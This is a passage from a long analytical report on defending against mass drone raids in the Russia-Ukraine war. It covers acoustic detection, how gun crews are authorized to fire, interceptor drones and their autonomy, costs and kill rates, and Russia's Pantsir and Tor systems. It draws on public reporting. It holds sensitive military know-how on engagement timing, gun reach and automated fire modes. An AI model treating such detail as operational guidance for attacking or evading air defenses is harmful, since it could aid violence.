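If the sound reaches pole A 3 seconds before pole B, the drone is 1,020 meters closer to A. All the points that fit this description lie on a curve called a hyperbola. A third pole adds a second curve, and the drone is where the two cross. Repeating the calculation every few seconds gives the drone's track, speed and heading. Since each Sky Fortress pole seems to carry only one microphone, timing is the more likely method, perhaps along with a cruder estimate based on which poles record the loudest noise.

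Sound also arrives late, taking about 15 seconds to travel 5 kilometers. In that time, a drone flying at 150 kilometers per hour covers some 600 meters, and one flying at 600 kilometers per hour, as the newest jet-powered drones can, covers 2.5 kilometers. The computer therefore has to estimate the drone's current position, and a small error in the heading makes that estimate much less accurate for a jet.

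Unlike radar, microphones give off no signal that could reveal their position. Petrov's *Ukraine conflict* describes how the organization behind Sky Fortress presented this passive detection to air-defense specialists. Microphones and radar complement each other, and Ukraine merges their data before sending it to the crews, who see the drone's route on a tablet. According to SOFX, operators need only a few hours of training to shoot down drones this way. SOFX also describes a raid in which the defenders stopped all but four of 84 drones. This was a single raid, and other weapons and sensors were presumably involved, so the result doesn't show how effective the microphones were on their own.

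### Who gives the order to fire

A mobile fire group protects an assigned sector. Hürriyet Daily News' *Jet-powered drones outpace Ukrainian defenses* describes the tablet of Volodymyr Serdiuk, who commands an air-defense unit near Kyiv. A circle on the screen marks his unit's stretch of airspace. In an article carried by Nordot, a platoon commander told a reporter in 2024 that radar troops warned his crews in advance, and that the crews watched and listened in their own sector and aimed as soon as they saw or heard the target.

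Taran and colleagues describe the chain of command for troops guarding a military site. The gunners report the drone and take their places. Their platoon commander, with permission from the head of the site, orders them to fire when the drone comes within range. A sample order consists of the gun's call sign, a numbered direction and the word "destroy". Each target needs approval, but the person who gives it is close to the gun and oversees few other guns.

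Before the raid, commanders also assign each gun a firing sector and forbid fire in certain directions, based on where villages and hazardous sites are. They can fit mechanical stops to keep the gun from pointing in those directions. This way, nobody has to spend time during the raid working out whether a village lies behind the drone.

Identification can also be very quick. In Frontliner's *The fight against Shaheds*, a fire-group commander with the call sign "Usach" says his crew's slogan is "Shoot down everything that flies." The slogan is close to "weapons free" status, although it isn't an order, and it leaves the crew little to decide except when to fire.

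Spreading the decisions over many crews greatly reduces the load on each one. Sixty drones in ten minutes gave a lone operator a load of 1.5, but if they crossed twenty sectors, three drones to a sector, each crew's load would be 0.075. Each new crew also brings its own gun, whereas a second operator at a central screen adds only the capacity to make decisions. Ukraine has extended this approach to private air-defense groups. One in Kharkiv Oblast has shot down a jet-powered drone flying at more than 400 kilometers per hour, according to hromadske's *Ukraine's private air defense group downs jet-powered Shahed drone*.

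The gain depends on the drones spreading out. If all sixty follow the same river through one sector, the load on that sector's crew returns to 1.5 and the other nineteen crews have nothing to shoot at. Russian planners had a reason to bunch their routes from early on. Taran and colleagues found that most drones followed highways, riverbeds and estuaries, which hid the engine noise and let them fly low.

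Ukraine sometimes uses electronic warfare and AI to steer drones into narrow corridors, where interceptors have a better chance of catching them, according to Hürriyet Daily News. But a gun crew beneath such a corridor may face far more targets than it can handle. After each large attack, Ukrainian forces study the drones' routes and interception points and adjust their deployments to keep crews in the right places, according to Ukrinform's *Shahed drone interception rate doubled over past four months*.

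### Out of reach

The guns' range was the first thing to prove inadequate. Taran and colleagues recommend rifles and light machine guns for drones up to 400 meters high, and heavy machine guns up to 1,500 meters. For a long time, Shaheds mostly flew no higher than 1 kilometer, where fire groups could hit them, according to the 7th Air Assault Corps' *50% More Shahed Drones Shot Down in the Corps' Area of Responsibility* (2025).

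The drones increasingly fly above 2 kilometers, and Usach told Frontliner that they climb as soon as they reach his positions. Faster approval would not help his crew, because the gun can't reach them. Portable missiles reach higher, but most groups still rely mainly on heavy machine guns.

Warnings often come late, too. Usach's crew frequently gets a warning only when it can already hear the drone, which may then be out of the gun's range within seconds. Valerii Romanenko, an aviation expert, blames poor coordination between sensors and crews. He wants to put radars weighing about 30 kilograms on the trucks and to track each drone from the moment it enters Ukrainian airspace, so that it doesn't suddenly "pop up" on a crew's tablet. In January 2026 the government announced an "anti-drone dome" that would join radars and acoustic sensors into one network.

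Jet-powered drones may now be able to slip past some of the microphones by making a silent final approach, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington (Vivdych, 2026, *Silent final approach may let Russian jet drones slip past*). A Ukrainian adviser denied a rumor that the drones carry an extra electric motor.

Decoys also use up ammunition. A crew that shoots at everything spends little time deciding whether a target is real, but it fires at the decoys too. In November 2022, three soldiers near the village of Trykhaty used a thermal imager to spot a Shahed, lit it with a searchlight and shot it down from 300 meters. That took 120 rounds, and a plywood or foam decoy might have taken as many.

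Russia has also begun to attack the crews directly. Euromaidan Press reported in *Russia is now using one Shahed to distract* (2026) that Russian operators first send a drone to check whether a mobile fire group is in place and how often it moves. One drone then draws the group's fire while operators steer a Shahed into it. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defense minister, has warned crews not to wait for orders from command, according to Euromaidan Press' *Flash warns air defense crews not to wait for orders*. The threat pushes authority further down the chain of command to the human crews, rather than to a machine.

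### Jet-powered drones and the six-second figure

Jet-powered Shaheds were rare until recently. Ukrainians reported up to eight on the night of July 30, 2025, according to LB.ua's *Reactive Shaheds* (2025). President Zelensky said Russia launched more than 2,730 in September 2026 and Ukraine stopped about 55 percent. Counts for August differ widely. The prime minister gave a figure of about 530, according to Myronyshena's *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November* (2026), while The Times of London put it at about 2,800.

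The 6,500 in that headline was a forecast. Owl Insight counted 2,809 jet-powered drones in November, but its count covered only nights. In the week of November 22 to 28, there were 1,126, almost 60 percent of all drones launched, according to h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026).

Jet-powered drones account for most of the recent trouble. In June 2026 Ukraine's defense minister said that the interception rate for Shahed-type drones had risen from 83 to 91 percent (Petrov, 2026, *Ukrainian Defence Minister outlines UAV interception gains and capability shortfalls*). The rate for propeller models has stayed near that level, at 89 percent in October and 91 percent in the last full week of November. The rate for jets was lower but rose from 66 percent in October to 77 percent in that November week.

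Faster drones can cut a mobile fire group's reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026). The figure seems to come from a report in The Times, which УНН covered in *Реактивные БПЛА рф делают мобильные группы ПВО Украины малоэффективными* (2026). Nobody appears to have published a measurement supporting it.

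Speed alone doesn't explain a tenfold drop. A jet that flies at 600 kilometers per hour is four times as fast as a Shahed cruising at 150, which would turn a minute into 15 seconds. Height can explain the rest. Suppose a gun reaches R meters in every direction and a drone flies straight over it at height h and speed v. The drone is then within reach for

T = 2√(R² − h²) / v

With R at 1,500 meters, the crew has this long to aim and fire:

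| Height of the drone | At 150 km/h | At 600 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 68 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 1,000 m | 54 seconds | 13 seconds |
| 1,400 m | 26 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 2,000 m | out of reach | out of reach |

Six seconds is therefore plausible for a fast drone near the top of the gun's range, or for a lower one that the crew notices late. The air defense as a whole has much more time, because it can track the same drone for many minutes. UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Can Hit 600 KM/H* lists interceptor drones and F-16 fighters among the defenses that Ukraine is expanding against jet-powered drones, and both can engage well beyond a machine gun's range.

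A crew with six seconds has no time to ask a distant headquarters for permission. Crews that already have authority to fire in their sector don't need to ask, but they still miss. Again and again that night, Serdiuk's crew saw a red marker race across the tablet and rushed outside, but the drone was already out of reach. He said his machine guns could not get a proper lock on such fast targets.

### Automated gun turrets

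A self-aiming turret could save some of those seconds, and UNITED24 Media includes anti-drone turrets among the defenses Ukraine is expanding. In turrets such as the Ukrainian-designed Sky Sentinel, software does the gunner's hardest task, tracking the drone and calculating how far ahead of it to aim.

That distance grows with the drone's speed. A heavy machine-gun bullet takes roughly 1.5 seconds to travel 1,000 meters. In that time, a drone moves about 60 meters at 150 kilometers per hour and 250 meters at 600. The soldiers at Trykhaty aimed only five or six drone-lengths ahead because they were firing at a slow drone from close range. Judging the lead by eye against a jet-powered drone at night is close to guesswork.

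People still choose where to place a turret, which directions it can't fire in and when to switch it on. A turret that aims automatically doesn't have to fire automatically, so it can work under either per-target approval or supervised automatic engagement. In a six-second pass, a person could probably press a trigger but would hardly have time to check what the target is.

Turrets of this kind cannot make their machine guns reach higher, so they cannot hit drones flying at 2 kilometers. The official totals for October 2026 do not separate interceptions by weapon, so they do not show how many drones the turrets shot down or whether they did better than a crew with the same gun.

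## How much of the work do interceptor drones do by themselves?

An interceptor drone is a cheap, fast drone built to destroy other drones in flight. Ukraine now relies on interceptors to stop many of the Shaheds that fly too high for its gun crews. Pilots still seem to steer most interceptors by video all the way to the target. Some newer models guide themselves at the end of the flight. In a combat test that Ukraine announced in June 2026, software flew nearly the whole interception, but a person selected the target and ordered the attack.

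### One interception by a piloted drone

Reuters' *Inside Ukraine's drive to defeat the dreaded Shahed drone* (2026) describes four soldiers in a van in the Kharkiv region, watching red and yellow dots on a screen. Theirs was one of about a thousand such crews. Radars and microphones usually give the first warning, and Ukraine's "Mission Control" software combines their tracks with other feeds, according to Air Force Times.

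A crew with a Sting, a quadcopter from the Ukrainian company Wild Hornets that can exceed 300 kilometers per hour, launches it when a Shahed comes within range. The pilot flies the Sting toward the Shahed's position on the radar picture, because the Shahed is still too far away for the Sting's camera to show it. A drone commander with the call sign "Phoenix", from the National Guard unit Lazar's Group, told Air Force Times that a good radar shows the pilot both drones. He said "We just need better radar" when asked what was holding interceptors back.

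Once the Shahed appears in the video, the pilot chases it, usually from behind. A Sting flying at 300 kilometers per hour gains 2 kilometers a minute on a Shahed flying at 180. The pilot then rams the Shahed or detonates a small warhead next to it. Russia has fitted some of its drones with rear-facing infrared spotlights to blind the pilot.

The video link limits how far away a pilot can fly the drone. A Sting can operate about 20 kilometers from its ground station, according to *A 4-watt video link passed Ukraine's state tests, its maker says* (Vivdych, 2026). Wild Hornets estimates that a stronger transmitter could extend this to 30 kilometers where nothing blocks the signal. That would more than double the area one crew can cover.

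### One pilot, one target

A pilot can't leave a Sting halfway to its target, so each interception occupies one pilot from launch to impact. The U.S. Army also says that traditional interceptors "require one operator per target".

Flying an interceptor takes far longer than approving a shot. If sixty drones arrive over ten minutes and each approval takes 15 seconds, a lone operator has a load of 1.5. If each interception instead takes a pilot five minutes, three to reach the Shahed and two to chase it, the load is 30. The defense would then need at least thirty pilots, even if every pilot hit the target on the first attempt.

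Approving each target adds almost no work with piloted interceptors, because the pilot already spends minutes on one target, sees it up close before striking and can break off if it turns out to be something else. Removing the approval requirement would not free any pilots.

Even a thousand crews can stop an attack only if enough of them are in the right place. If commanders spread them evenly over Ukraine's roughly 600,000 square kilometers and each could reach 20 kilometers, any given spot would be within range of about two crews, so sixty drones crossing it together would face two pilots.

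Wild Hornets' Hornet Vision Ctrl system lets experienced pilots remotely fly interceptors in other sectors, according to NV's *Wild Hornets' Sting S hits jet-powered Gerans as company plans mass production* (2026). Andrii Hrytseniuk, who heads the Ukrainian government's defense technology program, Brave1, says in The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine's Interceptor Drone Innovations Swatting Down Thousands Of Russian Shaheds* that pilots can now do this from anywhere in the world. A pilot in a quiet region can therefore help defend Kyiv during a raid. But somebody still has to place interceptors and a ground station near the attacking drones' route, and each interceptor in the air needs its own pilot.

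### What terminal homing adds

In camera-based terminal homing, software picks out the shape of a drone in the image and locks on, meaning it follows the same object from frame to frame. It then keeps correcting the interceptor's course until the interceptor reaches the drone.

Once the interceptor has locked on, it no longer needs its radio link. This helps against Shaheds carrying jammers, which Russia has begun to use, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*. Homing also handles the seconds that demand the most skill, so a less experienced pilot has a better chance of hitting. But it saves little of the pilot's time unless software can also fly the interceptor to the area. And if the link fails after the lock, nobody can call off the attack, even if the software has locked onto the wrong object.

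*Better Late Than Never, US and Allies Race toward Ukrainian Counter-Shahed Tech*, from the American research institute FPRI, compares several models. Pilots use goggles or a ground station to guide the Sting and the Bullet, a model from the Ukrainian company General Cherry. The Octopus, which Ukraine developed with British help for low-flying targets, uses image recognition to guide itself in the final approach. FPRI credits each of the three with well over a thousand kills, so this kind of self-guidance is past the experimental stage. Ukraine first licensed the Octopus technology for production in January 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian drones start autonomous Russian Shahed interceptions*.

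The American Merops interceptor can fly autonomously or under a pilot's control, and it can navigate when jamming blocks satellite signals or communications. It has a range of 5 to 20 kilometers and a top speed of 280 kilometers per hour, according to Army Times (2026). It can home in on a target using radar or the target's own heat or radio signals, which should help in darkness and cloud. Yet its standard crew is still a commander, one pilot and two technicians, according to Defence Blog's *Eric Schmidt's drone killer is now protecting U.S. troops in Germany*.

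Ukrainians disagree about how much their forces use such features. Phoenix said in early 2026 that his pilots "mostly operate manually" because the AI sometimes doesn't work. Hrytseniuk said in May that Ukraine mostly keeps the human "on the loop", able to arm, disarm or cancel. He said this destroys more Shaheds than waiting for a human decision, but gave no figures.

The two accounts may differ less than they seem to. Hrytseniuk's description could cover a pilot who picks out a Shahed, locks on and lets the software finish the attack, even though that pilot has approved the individual target. Wild Hornets says its drones have destroyed about 14,000 Shaheds and Gerberas. If that is roughly right, a drone that FPRI describes as piloted has made a large share of the interceptions.

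### The combat test near Kharkiv

On June 8, 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defense minister, announced the test in which software did most of the flying. Zavadska (2026) reported in *Ukraine Scales Up Autonomous Drones That Intercept Shaheds* that the system had passed combat testing in the Kharkiv region. A company in the Brave1 program had taken it from prototype to combat in less than a year.

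According to *Next-generation interceptors*, a statement by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, the operator follows targets in real time, selects one and gives the command to engage; the system then guides the interceptor to the target, identifies the enemy drone, tracks it and attacks. Fedorov described the operator's part as "one click".

The ministry says that this automates 95 percent of the interception cycle, from launching the interceptor to destroying the Shahed. It doesn't explain how the figure was calculated, which could be a share of the steps, the time or the pilot's workload. If it is a share of the time, the remaining 5 percent of a five-minute interception would be 15 seconds, in which an operator could still make the whole decision to attack.

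It is also unclear whether the percentage includes that decision, because the ministry counts from launch and the operator normally selects a target before the interceptor takes off. Detecting the Shahed and identifying it as hostile happen even earlier.

The 95 percent figure isn't a success rate either. In its statement, the ministry didn't say how many interceptors the crew launched, how many missed, what the weather was like or whether the operator could cancel after the click. These details matter more than the percentage to anyone deciding whether to trust the system in a raid.

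Such autonomy removes the pilot's reaction time, but the operator still has to look at each target and decide, so the system works under per-target approval. Euromaidan Press's statement that the autonomy "collapses the human reaction time" that slows air defense therefore applies only to the pilot.

The test nevertheless points to a big change in workload. If an operator spends 15 seconds on each decision and software then flies the interceptor for five minutes, one operator could in theory keep about twenty interceptors in the air instead of one. If each decision took a careful one-minute check, the number would fall to five. The main limit on the crew would then be the time people need to make decisions, rather than the number of pilots.

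### How many drones they destroy

By late February 2026, interceptor drones accounted for about 30 percent of the aerial targets that Ukraine destroyed, according to Colonel Yurii Cherevashenko of the Ukrainian Air Force, quoted in Valentyna Romanenko's *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (2026). Oleksandr Syrskyi, then commander-in-chief, said that interceptor drones destroyed more than 70 percent of the Shaheds downed over Kyiv that month.

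DroneXL (2026), citing The Economist, reports that interceptors made 70 percent of a record 1,704 Shahed kills nationally in January, a much higher share than Cherevashenko's 30 percent. The 70 percent covers only Shaheds, while Cherevashenko's figure seems to include reconnaissance drones and other types. Both figures can be right only if other weapons destroyed most of the non-Shahed drones.

Interceptors became more important during the spring. Hrytseniuk said in May that they destroyed most Shaheds. The overall interception rate peaked at around 95 percent that month, according to *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (Rushton, 2026).

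Mykhailo Drapatyi, Syrskyi's successor, gave reporters the newest figures on December 6, 2026. He said Ukraine stops 95 to 100 percent of ordinary Shaheds, depending on the weather, and at least 80 percent of jet-powered ones (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). His range for ordinary Shaheds is higher than the 91 percent the General Staff reported for propeller drones in late November. Fenbert does not report the share stopped by interceptor drones.

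Success per launch is harder to establish. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council puts the success rate of interceptor missions above 60 percent. UNITED24 Media reports that one Sting crew claims 95 percent, with about 200 targets destroyed between November and April. But Syrskyi said interceptors flew about 6,300 sorties in February and destroyed more than 1,500 drones, or about one kill for every four sorties.

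The rate in March was probably similar, again about one target destroyed for every four sorties. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that sorties rose by nearly 55 percent that month, which would make about 9,800. Syrskyi put the number of destroyed targets at more than 2,300, according to RBC-Ukraine's *One operator, multiple drones* (2026). The estimate assumes that his count covers March alone.

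The official 60 percent figure and the one-in-four figure could both be true if a "mission" can involve several interceptors. If each flight has a 24 percent chance of success, three flights at the same Shahed have a 56 percent chance of destroying it, and four have a 67 percent chance. Some sorties may also have ended without an attack because the pilot never found the target. The 95 percent figure is one crew's own record, and reporters are more likely to cover unusually successful crews.

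### What an interception costs

A Sting costs around $2,300, according to Rushton, and President Zelensky has put the cost of Ukrainian interceptors at $3,000 to $5,000. Air Force Times compares this with as little as $35,000 for a Shahed, slightly over $1 million for a missile from the NASAMS air-defense system and more than $3 million for a Patriot missile.

These prices are for one launch and don't include the cost of misses. The table gives the cost per drone destroyed at February's rate of one kill in 4.2 flights and at the official rate of 60 percent, assuming every flight uses up an interceptor.

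| Interceptor | Price | Cost per kill, February's rate | Cost per kill, 60 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sting | $2,300 | $9,700 | $3,800 |
| Ukrainian interceptor at Zelensky's upper price | $5,000 | $21,000 | $8,300 |
| Merops | $15,000 | $63,000 | $25,000 |

At either success rate, destroying a Shahed with the Ukrainian models costs less than the Shahed itself. Merops costs $15,000, according to Defence Blog, so using it against a $35,000 Shahed meets that standard only if more than 43 percent of launches succeed. Its success rate may well be higher than the Ukrainian average. Larger orders could cut its price to between $3,000 and $5,000, according to The War Zone.

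Comparing the interceptor's price with the Shahed's leaves out the damage the Shahed would have done. Borys, who commands the crew Reuters visited, said it would be worth using 50 interceptors to stop one Shahed. Fifty Stings cost $115,000, which is more than three times the price of a Shahed but about a ninth of the price of a NASAMS missile.

### Which resource runs out first

Missiles are scarce as well as expensive. No country makes enough of them to shoot down hundreds of drones a day, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Hunting Shahed and Orlan UAVs* (2026). A defender who relies on missiles is therefore likely to run out of them before the attacker runs out of drones.

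Interceptor drones largely removed that limit for propeller-driven Shaheds. Ukrainian units received more than 1,500 interceptors a day in December 2025 and January 2026, nearly seven times the February average of 225 sorties a day. Some of the remaining interceptors presumably went to training and reserves, or broke.

Ukraine had more trouble finding people to operate interceptors than making them. Zelensky said in January that Ukraine made about 1,000 interceptors a day but lacked pilots, according to Gwara Media. The next month, Cherevashenko said that staffing was the biggest challenge and production was not a problem. He invited gamers and IT specialists to apply.

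Yet the average crew does not seem to have been busy. Reuters gave the number of crews as a thousand in April, and at that number, the 6,300 sorties flown in February come to about six per crew. Many crews must have spent most nights waiting for a drone to come within range, or for a radar track good enough to follow. Too few pilots can reach a drone while it passes, and better radar or remote control might help as much as recruiting more pilots would.

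Neither Cherevashenko nor Phoenix blamed the time it takes to approve a target. Interceptor drones moved the main shortage, among the four things an attack can exhaust, from ammunition to crews and sensors.

### Too fast to chase

Jet-powered drones have made ammunition scarce again. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*, argues that they threaten the cheap part of Ukraine's defense that keeps the whole affordable. The fastest Ukrainian interceptors typically reach 300 to 400 kilometers per hour (ABC News, *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors*, 2026). The jet-powered Geran-4 cruises at 350 to 500 (Militarnyi, *Ukraine Tests Four Interceptors to Counter Jet-Powered Geran Drones*, 2026), so interceptors chasing it from behind usually fail to catch it.

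An interceptor can still meet a faster drone head-on, but the pilot then has very little time to aim. If the target becomes visible on camera at 500 meters, a Sting chasing a propeller-driven Shahed closes that distance in 15 seconds. If the same Sting flies straight at a jet-powered drone traveling at 500 kilometers per hour, they meet in just over 2 seconds.

This is a strong reason to automate the steering but a much weaker one to automate the decision to attack, which a person can make from the radar track before launch. Ukrainian manufacturers are training AI to guide the chase. Pilots sometimes succeed without the newest equipment. The Sting crew with the 95 percent record says it has hit a jet-powered drone of a type that can fly at up to 600 kilometers per hour.

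Interceptors are getting faster. Ukraine's defense minister said in August that four models might be able to shoot down jets, and by October the country was testing five. General Cherry has added a chemical accelerator to the Bullet. The Alexa Spatium, an interceptor with its own jet engine, has entered service.

Wild Hornets' new model, the Sting S, had destroyed about 10 Geran-4s and several Geran-5s by early October. Pilots flew most of these interceptions remotely. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported that the country shot down 2,688 jet-powered drones by all methods in October. Wild Hornets completed the first stage of combat testing of an anti-jet interceptor only in December, according to *How Ukraine Is Adapting Its Air Defenses to Russia's Jet-Powered Drones* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026). Manufacturers told the Associated Press in the fall that building enough of the new models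 and training pilots could take up to six months.

Fighter jets have filled much of the gap. Drapatyi said that F-16s bring down 40 percent of all jet-powered drones. He may have meant 40 percent of those destroyed, or 40 percent of those launched, which would be half of those destroyed. He also said that the supply of air-to-air missiles the F-16s need was a problem. Maintenance also grounds the jets part of the time.

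Even so, Ukraine failed to shoot down 255 jet Shaheds in the last full week of November, compared with roughly 70 drones of other types, according to Vivdych (2026) in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*.

### One operator, several interceptors

Several companies in the Brave1 program are working on letting one pilot control several interceptors at once. RBC-Ukraine described this as a plan in April 2026. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Developing AI-Driven Drone Swarms to Counter Russian Shaheds* calls it the most realistic near-term scenario. A true swarm of interceptors is a more distant goal. There seem to be no public figures for how many interceptors one Ukrainian operator has controlled in combat.

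The American IonStrike is designed for the same purpose. The U.S. Army has tested it with a launcher that holds four interceptors and is working on one that holds twelve. If a target turns out to be friendly, the operator can abort the attack in flight or send the interceptor to another target.

Being able to abort gives the operator more time to decide. In the earlier example of a drone flying at 300 miles per hour, the crew had 2.6 minutes before it had to fire an interceptor that needed one minute to arrive. If the crew can launch first and abort later, it can also use most of that minute to check the target, for a total of nearly 3.6 minutes. This works only while the radio link holds and the crew has interceptors to spare for false alarms.

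Hrytseniuk also described interceptors that may attack without a person selecting the target. Near the Black Sea coast, he said, small planes fly for hours "and when they find a Shahed, they destroy it". He didn't say whether a pilot or software recognizes the Shahed. If software recognizes it and attacks without waiting for a person, people have approved an area and a type of target but not each particular drone. There seems to be no public confirmation that Ukraine uses its interceptors this way.

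## How does Russia defend against mass drone raids?

Russia protects its most important sites with short-range missile systems, guns and jammers, and leaves much of its territory thinly defended. Its two main short-range missile systems, the Pantsir and the Tor, do much of each interception automatically, and the Tor's makers say it can also choose targets and fire without its crew. Ukrainian drones still get through. In the best-documented strikes, the reasons appear to be gaps in coverage, missed shots and perhaps a shortage of missiles. Evidence that slow human decisions contributed is hard to find.

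### Raids of more than a thousand drones

Russia's Defense Ministry says its forces brought down 1,336 Ukrainian drones over 16 regions overnight on November 16, 2026. This is the highest total it has reported in the war, according to EconoTimes' *Russia Reports Record 1,336 Ukrainian Drones Downed Overnight* (2026).

The number of drones that Russia's defense ministry says it shot down in a single night rose quickly in 2026. From the start of 2025 until the spring of 2026, the highest nightly totals were in the 300s, according to Europe Sun's *Russia stops record number of Ukrainian drones overnight*, a reprint from the Russian state outlet RT. The ministry then reported 556 drones one night in mid-May, 660 on June 26, and more than 1,200 on October 29. It again reported more than 1,200 on November 28, according to CNA's *Russia says shot down more than 1,200 Ukraine drones overnight* (2026).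 The Moscow Times' *Russian Military Intercepts Record 1.2K Ukrainian Drones Overnight* (2026) gives the ministry's October 29 figure as 1,214, while EconoTimes gives it as 1,254.

Nobody outside the Russian military can check these counts. They cover drones that Russia says it stopped, and official reports don't give the number that reached their targets, according to the Associated Press report *Russia fends off swarms of Ukrainian drones a day* (ABC News, 2026). Two batteries that fire at the same drone might both claim it. The ministry also normally counts only from 10 PM to 7 AM Moscow time. Ukrainian drones have hit a refinery in Omsk, about 2,500 kilometers from the border. At their usual 150 kilometers per hour, that flight takes nearly 17 hours, so part of it falls outside the counting period.

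Thomas Withington of RUSI told the Associated Press that, as a rule of thumb, 10 percent of drones get through and hit something. If that held on November 16, Ukraine launched almost 1,500 drones and nearly 150 of them hit. This could reconcile the Kremlin spokesman's description of the defense as very effective with Kirichenko's (2026) claim, in *Russia's Air Defense Problems Are Growing*, that drones strike Russian targets "almost at will".

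It is hard to tell from the national total whether operators had enough time to approve fire. If the 1,336 drones had been spread evenly over nine hours, a single operator taking 15 seconds per approval would have been busy only 62% of the time, and Russia doesn't publish how many drones reached any one battery within a few minutes.

### From missile rings to nets

Moscow has the densest defenses. Its oil refinery, 15 kilometers from the Kremlin, lies behind almost four rings of missile sites and has a Pantsir on a tower beside it, according to BlackSeaNews' *Після розгрому НПЗ за 15 км від Кремля, рашисти схоже притягнули* (2026).

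The tower helps because Ukrainian drones fly very low, and the curve of the Earth hides them from a radar near the ground. Over flat, open land, a radar at height h₁ can detect a drone at height h₂, both in meters, out to roughly

d = 4.1 (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometers

A radar 5 meters above the ground has a line of sight of about 27 kilometers to a drone flying at 20 meters. Raising the radar to 30 meters extends this to about 41 kilometers. Even the lower radar would give the crew about 11 minutes' warning of a drone flying at 150 kilometers per hour. In practice, trees and buildings can block the line of sight until the drone is much closer, and a small drone is hard to detect at long range.

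Sites outside Moscow often depend on guns. In October 2026, Ukrainian strikes hit three of the six largest data centers run by the Russian internet company Yandex, all outside the Moscow region. Video shows small-arms fire at the drones, probably from mobile fire groups or automatic turrets, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones are hitting Russia’s biggest data centers* (2026). Meduza concludes that Russia lacks the resources to build a layered drone defense anywhere except Moscow.

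Russia jams drones too, with considerable success, according to TWZ's *Russia Jumps Into Purpose-Built Drone-Hunting Drone Weapons Space*. Russian authorities have also shut down mobile internet across whole regions, for residents as well as drones, because a drone with a SIM card can use the phone network to send video or determine its position.

Russian authorities also close airports during raids. This protects passengers and makes targets easier to identify because fewer harmless aircraft are on radar. Russian air defenses hit an Azerbaijan Airlines passenger jet during a drone alert in December 2024.

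The last layer is a physical barrier, which doesn't require anyone to detect or identify a drone or decide to fire at it. Rostec, Russia's state-owned arms and technology corporation, is testing a metal framework with nets, called Pautina, at several fuel and energy sites. According to Xinhua's *Russia unveils anti-drone system to protect industrial facilities* (2026), Rostec says Pautina can stop a 200-kilogram drone flying at 250 kilometers per hour. Someone has to repair the nets after a hit.

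### What a Pantsir or Tor crew decides

A Pantsir is a vehicle armed with missiles and two 30-millimeter guns. Its search radar can track up to 20 aircraft-sized targets, according to CSIS's *Pantsir S-1*, and a second radar or a camera then follows the ones to engage. The vehicle steers each missile to its target by radio, so the crew doesn't have to pilot it like an interceptor drone. Their main tasks are to decide what to shoot, in what order and with which weapon.

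The Tor carries only missiles and launches them vertically. The table compares the Pantsir-S1 with the Tor-M2KM, a self-contained module that fits on a truck, a railway car or a ship. All figures except the Pantsir's launch time come from Rostec's *The Pantsyr System* (2025), CSIS, and Morris in *Fleet 2026*.

| | Pantsir-S1 | Tor-M2KM |
|---|---|---|
| Crew | 2 or 3 | 2 |
| Targets engaged at once | 4 | 4 |
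| Missiles ready to fire | 12 | 8 |
| Time to launch | 1.5 seconds (claimed) | 5 to 10 seconds after detection |

Each Pantsir can engage up to four targets at once, but only when its radar guides the missiles. Four vehicles can therefore engage 16 if their crews avoid choosing the same ones. An official of Russia's arms-export agency told Janes in 2025 that the camera on the Pantsir-S1M, a newer version, can guide only one missile at a time. A crew that loses a low-flying drone on radar and switches to the camera therefore loses most of its capacity.

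The Tor also has an automatic mode in which it can guard a designated area by itself and shoot down everything its IFF system doesn't identify as friendly, according to a report from the Russian state news agency TASS carried by Air Recognition (2021). When the crew is watching, this is supervised automatic engagement under a rule close to "weapons free". The rule is dangerous near an open airport because airliners don't carry Russian military IFF equipment. Nobody seems to have published how often Russian crews use the automatic mode.

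The Tor's automation may also fail when its crew needs it most. The system's chief designer said it could work autonomously but needed an operator under heavy jamming, according to Army Recognition's *Russian-made TOR SA-15 Gauntlet air defense missile system will become fully robotized* (2016). The operator then has to take over just as the radar picture becomes hardest to read. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) found this pattern in accidents with other automated air-defense systems, where automation had minimized the operators' role while making it "impossibly complex".

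In a long raid, reloading limits a Tor's rate of fire far more than human approval does. Suppose a crew takes 15 seconds to approve each target and 18 minutes to reload. It fires its eight missiles in two minutes, so it can engage 24 drones an hour. If automatic firing cut the time per target to 5 seconds, the missiles would last 40 seconds and the rate would rise to just under 26 drones an hour.

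The case for automatic fire is strongest when drones arrive in a tight group and the launcher is full. If ten drones pass within one minute, a crew has time to fire at four, while an automatic system can fire at eight before its launcher is empty.

A Pantsir commander with the call sign "Shield" said his crew ran out of missiles during a raid. The crew engaged four drones on the move and eight more from a fixed position, then reloaded six missiles and engaged another four, according to www1.ru's *Уничтожить за полторы секунды* (2025). A full load is twelve missiles, so each one would have had to destroy a drone in the first two engagements unless the guns helped. That success rate looks too high, and this is his own account in a Russian outlet. But it is plausible that the crew ran out of missiles, even though he also said that crews make decisions in fractions of a second.

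Rostec's answer to mass raids is to put more missiles on each launcher. The Pantsir-SMD-E, a version of the Pantsir air-defense system for protecting industrial sites, can carry 48 small missiles instead of 12 large ones. Human approval could then become the next bottleneck. If an operator took 15 seconds to approve each target, approving 48 would take 12 minutes, during which a drone flying at 150 km/h would cover 30 kilometers.

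### Yolka, an interceptor without a pilot

Russia's best-known interceptor drone, the Yolka, homes in on its target by itself, unlike the piloted models that make up much of Ukraine's interceptor force. A soldier turns a key, releases the safety, points a handheld launcher at a drone and pulls the trigger. The interceptor's sensor locks on to the target at up to 800 meters, according to a platoon's deputy commander in www1.ru's *Anti-aircraft gunners launch the "Yolka" drone interceptor with a regular key* (2026).

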